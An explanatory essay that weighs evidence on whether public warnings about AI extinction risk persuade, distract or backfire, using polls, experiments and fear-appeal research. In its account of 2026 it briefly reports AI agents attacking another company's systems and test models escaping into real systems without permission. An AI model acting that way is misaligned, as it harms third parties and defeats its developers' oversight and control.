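# Should advocates raise public concern about AI risk, and when do warnings backfire?

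## What it means to raise public concern, and what counts as backfire

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. For decades only a small number of researchers and philosophers discussed it. Since 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies have also said publicly that they take it seriously, and the people most worried about it now argue over how forcefully to warn the public. Some want to alarm the public because they expect governments to leave a fast-growing industry alone until voters object. Others share the fear but prefer to work quietly with experts and officials, because they think mass alarm is hard to control and could make the world less safe.

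The case for alarm starts from competition between companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, argued that people inside the companies see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). If he is right, persuading the leaders of one company achieves little. Only governments can bind all the companies at once, and advocates of alarm doubt that governments will do so without being asked. Coxon also held that private companies should not make this decision alone, which would be a reason to inform the public even if no law followed.

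The case for quiet work is that AI seems to need technical rules, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities or who gets to inspect a company's training methods. A few well-briefed officials can do much of this work without public pressure, and the public may want something different. Politicians also rarely reverse positions they have taken publicly, and a ministry may stop consulting an adviser who has accused it of negligence on television.

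Discretion also has a downside, because an official who hears only sensible-sounding statements could fairly conclude that there is no hurry. In his resignation posts, reproduced in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Coxon complained that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while admitting in private that they are afraid.

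Much of the disagreement rests on guesses about whether officials would act without pressure and how soon dangerous AI systems will arrive. If they arrive within this decade, slow persuasion may finish too late. If they are thirty years off, someone who warns loudly now and looks foolish in 2030 will have wasted credibility. Many people both try to persuade officials and warn the public. In 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to a Senate committee about AI regulation and signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

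### Concern, salience, support and mobilisation

"Raising concern" about AI can mean increasing any of four things. Public concern, strictly, is how worried people say they are about a risk when a pollster asks them. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people name as important without prompting. Support for a policy is the share of people who favour a particular measure, such as a pause in AI development, after hearing it described. Mobilisation is action on an issue that takes time, money or some other sacrifice, such as protesting, donating, contacting a legislator or changing one's vote.

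Concern and salience are easy to confuse because pollsters measure both. To measure concern, they may ask how likely AI is to destroy humanity, a question that mentions AI and takes little effort to answer. Salience is measured with an open question, such as what the country's most important problem is, so respondents have to think of AI unaided. Someone can sincerely say that AI may end the human race and still answer the open question with high rents.

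Attitudes to AI show how much the four can differ. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an online essay, collects the figures. The Pew Research Center found 37 per cent of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 52 per cent by mid-2026. In October 2025 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 per cent said somewhat or very likely. Many people also wanted restraint, with 48 per cent favouring a pause and 31 per cent opposing one in a poll from mid-September 2026. Yet only about 300 people came when the campaign groups PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched past the London offices of several AI companies in February 2026. PauseAI called it the largest protest ever held specifically on AI safety.

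The essay offers less evidence on salience. AI was not among the 16 subjects in Gallup's March 2026 survey of American worries, but Gallup chose the list, so the omission is little evidence of how much the public worries about AI. The comparison with the march is also rough, because the polls are American and the march was in London. The march took place half a year before the warnings of September 2026, so its size cannot show whether those warnings moved anybody to act. The figures do show that concern in the United States rose by 15 points in five years, while the largest protest on the subject anywhere in that time was still small enough to fit in a school hall. A campaigner who reports a rise in concern has therefore not yet shown that people will give more time or money to the cause.

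### What counts as backfire

A warning backfires when it leaves the warner further from their goal than saying nothing would have. A stricter definition covers only cases where people hear that AI is dangerous and then believe it less than they did before. The wider definition also includes cases where people fully believe the warning and the outcome is still worse.

Whether a warning backfires therefore depends on whose goals it is judged against. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, reported that the AI companies' worst case was losing control of the politics, with both parties rushing to slow or stop AI before an election. PauseAI would consider the same rush a great success. Amodei has asked for slower progress but has said that he does not mean a halt, so a warning from him that ended in a complete ban would have failed by his standards, even though PauseAI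 would have counted it as a success.

The simplest way for a warning to fail is for people to reject it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. The researchers then asked a new sample whether they agreed and why. Of those who disagreed, 36 per cent said other problems mattered more, 23 per cent did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22 per cent thought AI was not yet a threat. Several objected to ranking AI with the other risks, including one who wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad."

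Rethink Priorities raised the possibility that comparing AI with other threats provokes a backlash, but said the data did not clearly show one. That caution is right, because a person can find the comparison with nuclear war silly and still be just as worried about AI as before.

Even a warning that persuades people on average can do damage through polarisation, a widening gap between political groups. If one party's supporters grow more worried and the other's grow less worried, average concern may hardly change, but a law that needs votes from both parties becomes harder to pass.

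Other people accept a warning and do nothing about it. They may feel helpless, assume that somebody competent is dealing with the problem, or grow tired of hearing about it, which repetition makes more likely. One person who rejected the CAIS sentence remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later".

Warnings can also damage the warner's credibility. A dated prediction can fail publicly, and audiences look for motives. When AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing", as VandeHei and Allen put it. Warnings that work as marketing backfire in a different way, by attracting support for the technology the warner fears. An investor who hears that a product might overpower the human race could decide that it is worth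 owning, and a general could decide that his country must have it before its rivals do. Investors may not react that way, though. According to The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*, the September warnings might complicate Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

Finally, advocates may win the law they sought and later regret it. Some critics believe that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to invite regulation that would benefit only the dominant firms. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, objects instead that people who blindly believe talk of extinction will miss real risks such as economic upheaval. Legislators with limited time might write rules for the remote danger and neglect proximate harms, which are those people can already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs or damage to children.

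None of these outcomes proves backfire by itself, because each could have come about without the warning. What matters is a difference:

effect of a warning = outcome with the warning − outcome under silence

Comparing support before and after a campaign can mislead, because support might have changed without the campaign. Suppose 50 per cent of voters favour a licensing law for AI, and support falls to 46 per cent after advocates run a frightening campaign. If the industry was about to buy advertisements that would have cut support to 40 per cent had nobody answered them, the campaign left support six points higher than it would otherwise have been. A campaign can also backfire while support rises. Suppose support rises from 50 to 55 per cent after a campaign, in a month when news of an accident would have lifted it to 60 per cent without the campaign. The campaign then reduced support by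 five points.

Each kind of failure has to be compared with what would have happened without the warning. People who reject a sentence about extinction may have dismissed the idea long before they read it. Political parties that disagree over AI safety might have done so anyway, since they disagree over most things. Most people who do nothing after a warning would have done nothing without one. Insiders who keep quiet can lose credibility as well, if something terrible happens and their private fears come out afterwards. Investors had reasons to put money into AI before anybody mentioned extinction, and a legislature may already have been drafting a clumsy law about chatbots or data centres.

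An experiment can compare a warning with silence by using a control group that reads nothing about AI, but judgements about a national controversy rest on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. If the people who are worried said nothing, companies would still advertise and politicians would still talk about a race with China. Advocates of quiet work are not proposing silence either, and a public warning could do better than saying nothing but worse than a year of patient briefings. That comparison is harder to make, but it probably matters most to somebody deciding how to spend that year.

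### Public warnings from 2023 to 2025

The recent series of warnings about AI began in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but no leading company paused.

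Because the letter specifically demanded a pause, critics could attack that demand without addressing the danger. Amodei (2026) was still doing so three years later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He added that the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and that studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

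The CAIS sentence, published two months after the letter, stated a priority but demanded no particular measure, so people who would never have agreed on a pause could sign it together. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed, as did academic critics of their industry. The breadth of the list made the sentence hard to dismiss, but without a specific demand it gave governments no guidance on how to act.

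In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every mental task. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, that nobody knows how to ensure such a system has the aims its makers intended, and that a superintelligence with other aims would kill everyone in the course of pursuing them. They want an international ban on building it. They state both their fear and their demand about as strongly as anyone could, and a reader who doubts the certainty in the title may not read any further.

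### September 2026

By late summer 2026, the public had heard about real incidents as well as arguments. In July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that summer, within roughly a week of each other, that models under test had escaped and got into real computer systems without permission. Some executives had also begun to talk about slowing down. The New Indian Express' *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as 'negative' forces* (2026) reports that Anthropic called in June for companies to slow or suspend development, and that Altman said in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily.

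On Tuesday 8 September Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and explained why on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he denied that this was a marketing stunt.

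Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, replied the same night. He wrote that Coxon was correct, and said of the chance that AI would kill all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

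Hubinger's number is a personal judgement, and he showed no calculation behind it. VandeHei and Allen, who published the exchange the next morning, called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but still urged members of Congress to pay attention, because the people giving the warnings had seen models that the public had not. A percentage alone also leaves out what anyone could do about the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November with proposed principles for legislation, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He objected to picturing AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds of disaster.

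Fortune reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and VandeHei and Allen reported 142 million views within about 36 hours. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so far fewer people will have read the whole thread. Even so, the audience was extraordinary for a junior employee who had been at Anthropic for four months. Amodei had issued similar warnings for years and drawn a much smaller response, and VandeHei and Allen attributed the difference to tone and timing. By Wednesday afternoon, members of both parties in Congress were alarmed. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator and one of the most vocal advocates in Washington for beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were necessary.

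On Saturday 12 September Amodei published his essay on pacing. He gave two reasons for having changed his mind about speed. AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. And the Hugging Face attack had shown agents acting together against targets that nobody had told them to attack. Within six to twelve months, he feared, a more capable group of the same kind could take over the entire internet. Amodei proposed three steps:

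- Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that Altman and Musk, who owns a competing AI company, endorsed Amodei's call within the day. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition to the US government. But Anthropic had committed only to letting the evaluators in, and the slowdown still depended on agreement between competitors and help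 from governments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but asked why Amodei should be trusted to set its pace when he was winning it and a share sale was in preparation.

President Trump dismissed concerns about AI risk. On Sunday, during a visit to Ireland, he told reporters that "negative" forces were "bringing up things that won't happen". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes his posts from Monday, in which he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Later that day he phoned in to an interview with the head of the chipmaker Nvidia at a technology conference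 in Los Angeles and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

Trump's response is a less clear case of backfire than it looks when compared with what he might have done if the advocates had stayed silent. Six days after Coxon's resignation, he was telling his supporters that the danger was an invention, though the advocates wanted his government's help. But he had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI oversight in 2025 and had long resisted calls for more regulation. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, describes him as an accelerationist from the start, so the warnings can hardly have turned an ally against the advocates. Basu does report that Trump began to talk about the subject differently, listing AI safety with the Russia investigation and climate change as another hoax aimed at him personally. This gave his supporters a reason to take sides on a question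 that many of them may never have thought about.

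## Do warnings about AI change what people believe?

A warning about AI can influence Congress or divide the parties only if some of the people who hear it believe it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from experiments that give the warning to a random group of people and compare them with a control group. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, with 10,800 participants in total.

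### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They tested 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before they had any data.

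One group of participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started with real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. After reading, participants in February rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In May, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In June, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

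The extinction headlines persuaded people a little. In February, people who had read them rated AI's capability to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. In June the difference was 0.25 points. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not moving. The June experiment also asked the question on a ten-point scale, and ratings rose by 0.31 points. That is about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and chance could explain it after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

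That correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Even if all of them were false, three or four would have appeared statistically significant at the usual threshold, which allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The rise on the five-point scale survived the correction in both February and June, which makes it the most dependable result in the article.

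In June, participants in every group still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. The scale may partly explain this, since someone who rates mass unemployment a nine can rate human extinction only one point higher.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test a common objection, that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI already does. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* uses that editorial as its main example of the view. Lennard (2026) made the case again on 14 September in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She pointed out that the heads of the AI companies were asking for a slowdown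 just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

By her argument, talk of an apocalypse would suit the companies even if their executives believed every word of it. Attention is limited, and a senator who uses a hearing to ask about superintelligence has less time to ask about surveillance or the water that data centres use.

People who had read about extinction mostly did not take present harms less seriously than the control group did, so the objection does not seem to hold for ordinary readers. In February they rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms than the control group did, as though worrying about one risk had made them worry more about the other. The June experiment found a rise of 0.12 points, which chance could explain.

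In May, however, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce such a gap after allowing for all the other tests, was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A critic could fairly say that the distraction hypothesis only narrowly missed confirmation. The June experiment, which was larger and asked each participant about every harm instead of just one, found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero. The larger test deserves more weight, but the two results together are less clear-cut than the article's title suggests. Hoes was more careful in a university press release, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, saying only that talking about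 distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

Ratings can also miss distraction. A distracted person fails to think of something, but the questions named the present harms for participants. Somebody who forgot about biased hiring software while reading about extinction would have been reminded of it by the question. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could give everything an eight without having to choose between risks. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people in the earlier experiments to rank risks against each other, but their article bases its conclusion on the ratings.

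Readers' beliefs also don't determine how a ministry spends its budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against the claim that warnings distract individuals from documented harms. It leaves open how warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Other researchers argue that an influential agenda can push documented harms out of view in these areas.

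*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines three claims behind that wider version of the objection: that politicians turned towards future dangers, that talk of extinction caused the turn, and that such a turn would come at the expense of current problems. It finds the claims largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held up or grown while talk of extinction spread. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 fits that finding, since it dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. The British government's AI summit, held days later, fits it less well, because most of its sessions on risk were about catastrophe.

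Growing attention to present harms is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because ChatGPT made every question about AI more prominent, and attention to those harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. The evidence is mostly against the claim that extinction warnings distract readers from present harms. The warnings could still distract institutions, and an experiment with headlines is unlikely to settle whether they do.

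### Which messages people choose

Persuading people that AI is dangerous does not necessarily get them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) looked for the messages most likely to produce action. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for a think tank. They take the risk of extinction seriously but argue for mobilising the public around harms closer to people's daily lives, so they were defending a strategy as well as studying which messages work.

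On 20 and 21 October 2025, researchers surveyed 1,063 people in the United States online. They had written 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so a typical message came up three or four times. The researchers turned these picks into scores using a technique called maximum difference scaling. A message scores around zero if people pick it as most compelling about as often as they pick it as least compelling.

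The theme of jobs ranked first, and children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it was second-worst in some groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

These scores are purely relative, because respondents had to choose a most and a least compelling message even if all four alarmed or bored them. Coming last does not show that messages about extinction leave people unmoved, let alone that they put people off. The survey had no control group and did not measure beliefs before and after people read the messages, so it could not have detected backfire.

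The study also didn't measure mobilisation. The researchers wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they had participants pick a sentence on a screen, which takes almost no effort. Their focus groups give some reason to doubt that the winning theme would move people to act. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

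With only three messages per theme, a single message can also change a theme's score a lot. One of the mental health messages described an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real, and respondents disliked it so much that it lowered the whole theme's score. Without it, the theme averaged about zero. Better messages about extinction might also have scored higher. The messages about weapons of mass destruction got a middling score, even though they also described a danger that could kill enormous numbers of people, and they appealed particularly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Perhaps people can picture a weapon more easily than a superintelligence, in which case the scale of the disaster is not what put them off the extinction messages.

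Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches, which show interest more than belief. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak in May 2023, when CAIS published its one-sentence statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when news spread of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. The researchers concede that search data are volatile and do not predict lasting engagement.

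This is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants also found present harms more believable. A message about extinction can raise belief in extinction by a quarter of a point even if people pick a message about jobs whenever they have to choose between the two. An advocate with thirty seconds of a stranger's time therefore has some reason to talk about jobs, but the Seismic test offers no evidence that doing so would help convince the stranger of the risk of extinction.

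### Newcomers, experts and people who disagree

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied the effect of an hour-long event, a much longer warning than a headline or a single sentence. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counter-arguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people came, and 89 of them filled in the same anonymous survey before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

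The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but people chose from seven ranges, so this was a move of only one step, from "40 to 60" to "60 to 80". The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

Most of the change came from people who were fairly new to the subject. Among the 15 who said they had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rise was 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rise was three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have given more weight to the counter-arguments, such as the possibility that language models absorb human values from human writing. Two people are too few to support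 any explanation, and the experts may already have heard the arguments.

People who give up an evening for a book with that title are not a representative sample of the public. Before Soares spoke, their average estimate was 50.5 per cent, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2 per cent, with a median of 5. There was no control group, and Soares was one of the two authors. The audience could also guess what answer he hoped for, although anonymity should have reduced the pressure to give it. Another 40 people answered before the event but not after it, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the average shift would look larger than it was. The survey is decent evidence that the long version of the argument can persuade interested newcomers, but it provides very little evidence about people who would never have come.

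In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans who rejected the CAIS statement on AI risk for their reasons. The most common was that other problems mattered more. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43 against 28 per cent), and many of those who gave it had climate change in mind. About 9 per cent of the comments said that AI would always remain under human control, and 5 per cent said that it was not capable or conscious enough to do harm. Only 2.9 per cent dismissed the danger as science fiction, the reaction that advocates often worry about.

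Many respondents also seemed to think that nobody needed to worry about AI until it was dangerous. One said that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not even take down a text message reliably. Events may do more than arguments to weaken that objection. Someone who believed in 2023 that AI only does what people program it to do could since have read about agents attacking Hugging Face. But people don't always give their real reasons, and someone who loses one objection can find another. Rethink Priorities suggested explaining why preparations must start early, and wondered whether "extinction" was less persuasive than "severe harm". Both ideas would be easy to test with a control group.

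### September 2026 as a natural experiment

The warnings of September 2026 were much bigger than anything a researcher could arrange. In a natural experiment, an event exposes some people to an influence but not other, similar people. These warnings reached almost everyone, so researchers can only compare the public before 8 September with the public after it.

Four national polls asked Americans about AI before the month was over:

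- The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a survey that the firm Public First ran online for *Politico* on 13–15 September, with 2,064 adults. Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17 per cent called it "almost certain", 20 per cent significant and 26 per cent moderate, which makes 63 per cent in all.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it.
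- AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) covers interviews with 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Asked about the speed of AI development in the United States, 64 per cent said it was too fast and 8 per cent too slow.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, or 73 per cent together.

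All of these polls found a worried public, but their percentages measure different things. Quinnipiac asked about concern, and people can be concerned about something they think is improbable, such as a house fire. Public First asked about the size of a risk. AP-NORC's question did not mention danger, and someone might think AI is moving too fast because of electricity bills. Press coverage quickly loses these distinctions. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described everyone who saw at least a moderate risk as afraid.

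The answers a poll offers can matter as much as the question. Public First's poll for *Politico* offered a pause in development or continued progress, and 48 per cent chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do. Only 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent preferred slowing down. Many of the people who chose a pause in the first poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been offered. That is a more likely explanation for the difference than a change in public opinion within a fortnight.

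The same polls give some further evidence on distraction. After weeks of argument about rogue AI, Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. People plainly still cared about jobs after the warnings, but without a poll from August we can't tell whether the warnings had made them care slightly less.

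### Why 53 and 63 per cent do not make a rise

In October 2025 YouGov found that 53 per cent of Americans thought AI somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Eleven months later, just after the warnings, Public First had 63 per cent seeing at least a moderate risk of the same thing. It is tempting to subtract one from the other and credit the warnings with ten points. But a gap between two polls has several parts:

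observed gap = change in opinion + difference in wording + difference in sample + chance

Sampling error alone cannot explain the ten-point gap between the two polls, at least if the online panels behaved like random samples. Public First gave a margin of error of 2.2 points, and the same formula gives about 2.3 points for YouGov's 1,770 respondents. The margin of error for the difference between the two polls is the square root of 2.2² + 2.3², or about 3.2 points.

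The difference in wording could easily explain the gap between the two polls. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, close to Hubinger's figure, might well say no when YouGov asks whether AI is likely to destroy humanity, yet call the risk moderate or even significant when Public First asks how big it is. That person would be counted in Public First's 63 per cent but not in YouGov's 53 per cent, without having changed their mind. The result also depends on which answers are counted. If only "significant" and "almost certain" count, Public First's total drops to 37 per cent, and fear of AI appears to have fallen by 16 points between the two polls.

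Differences between samples can be just as large. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found 59 per cent agreement with the CAIS statement. A YouGov poll of 1,001 voters that July, which Kestin and Soares cite, found 70 per cent agreement with the same statement. Voters differ from adults in general, and pollsters differ in how they recruit people, weight answers and lay out the options.

When a pollster repeats a question with the same wording, answer options and way of reaching people, any difference in the results mostly reflects chance or a change in opinion. Quinnipiac did this with a question about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53 per cent expected more harm than good, little changed from March 2026, even though the most talked-about warnings about AI to date came between the two polls.

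The question was not about extinction, and Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that beliefs about extinction can change while views of everyday harm do not. YouGov has also tracked concern about AI ending humanity, and its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a rise since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, suggests that concern has risen in the United States as a whole, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar trend in Britain. Together, the polls make some increase in concern about the gravest risks plausible, but they don't show how large it is.

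Even an exact repeat of the March poll would leave the cause of any change uncertain. Between March and September the public also heard about the attack on Hugging Face and the summer's other incidents, any of which could have frightened people even without Coxon's warning. To isolate the warning's effect, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question on about 7 September and again on 10 September. By the time Public First began its interviews on 13 September, Trump had started telling reporters that the danger was not real, so that poll measured opinion after both the warning and the denial.

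### How long the effects last

Hoes and Gilardi measured beliefs in the same survey that showed people the headlines, and Kestin and Soares measured them at the end of the evening. The Seismic test did not measure changes in belief. None of the three shows what people believed a month later.

For an advocate, how long the effect lasts may be the most important gap in the evidence. Suppose the 0.28-point effect from February 2024 halved every week. After four weeks less than 0.02 points would be left, and a campaign would have to keep warning people to maintain the effect. If the effect lasted, concern raised in one month could still help a law that took a year to pass.

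Repetition might help, but nobody in these studies was warned on more than one occasion. People who follow the news have heard every few months since 2023 that AI may end the world, usually with a rebuttal from someone who finds the idea ridiculous. Another warning could strengthen the earlier ones or bore people, and an experiment in which people read five headlines in one sitting can't show which. The experiments also don't test the effect of the messenger. Coxon had just given up his job over the danger when he wrote his posts, which probably made them more persuasive, while Hoes and Gilardi's headlines had no such person behind them. A researcher could attribute the same text to a resigning employee, a chief executive and a campaigner, and measure which version changes people's beliefs most.

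Researchers can measure how long an effect lasts by interviewing the same people again. Harvard's audience answered anonymously, so nobody can match their March answers to new ones. But many polling firms keep standing panels, and any firm that asked its panel about AI in August 2026 can still ask the same people the same questions and find out how much of September's fear remains.

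## When fear leads to action and when it leads to avoidance

A warning about AI can frighten two people equally but lead one to phone her representative and the other to stop reading about AI. Psychologists have studied this split since the 1950s, mostly with health messages. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat to them. Most of their theories hold that how people react depends on efficacy, the belief that a response to the threat would work and that they can carry it out, alone or with others.

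### Witte's model

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, introduced the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why frightening messages sometimes fail, which earlier theories had struggled to do. Her *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) applied the model to technological hazards as well as disease.

People who hear a warning first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. If they find the threat trivial or irrelevant, they think no further about it and do nothing. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses and cause lung cancer. Testing was cheap and simple, but the American public largely ignored advice to test, partly because people assumed their own homes had less radon than average.

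If the threat seems serious, people then judge whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). When a message doesn't address these questions, people rely on what they already believed.

People who feel more able to cope than threatened try to control the danger, for instance by wearing sunscreen after a warning about skin cancer. Those who feel more threatened try to control their fear instead. They may refuse to think about skin cancer, tell themselves that the danger is exaggerated, or resent whoever is trying to scare them.

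In this model, the threat determines how strongly someone reacts, and efficacy determines whether they act or avoid the issue. Someone with moderate confidence in the response becomes more willing to act as the threat grows, until it seems too big for anything they could do and they give up. An advocate who makes the message scarier every year while offering the same weak remedy could lose some of the people who had taken it most seriously.

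Warnings about AI often describe the danger without showing that people can do anything about it. In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger gave a frightening estimate of the risk and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which gives readers a reason to doubt that anybody can deal with the danger.

### Scoring two messages about AI

Witte also proposed a way to diagnose an audience before writing to it:

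score = perceived efficacy − perceived threat

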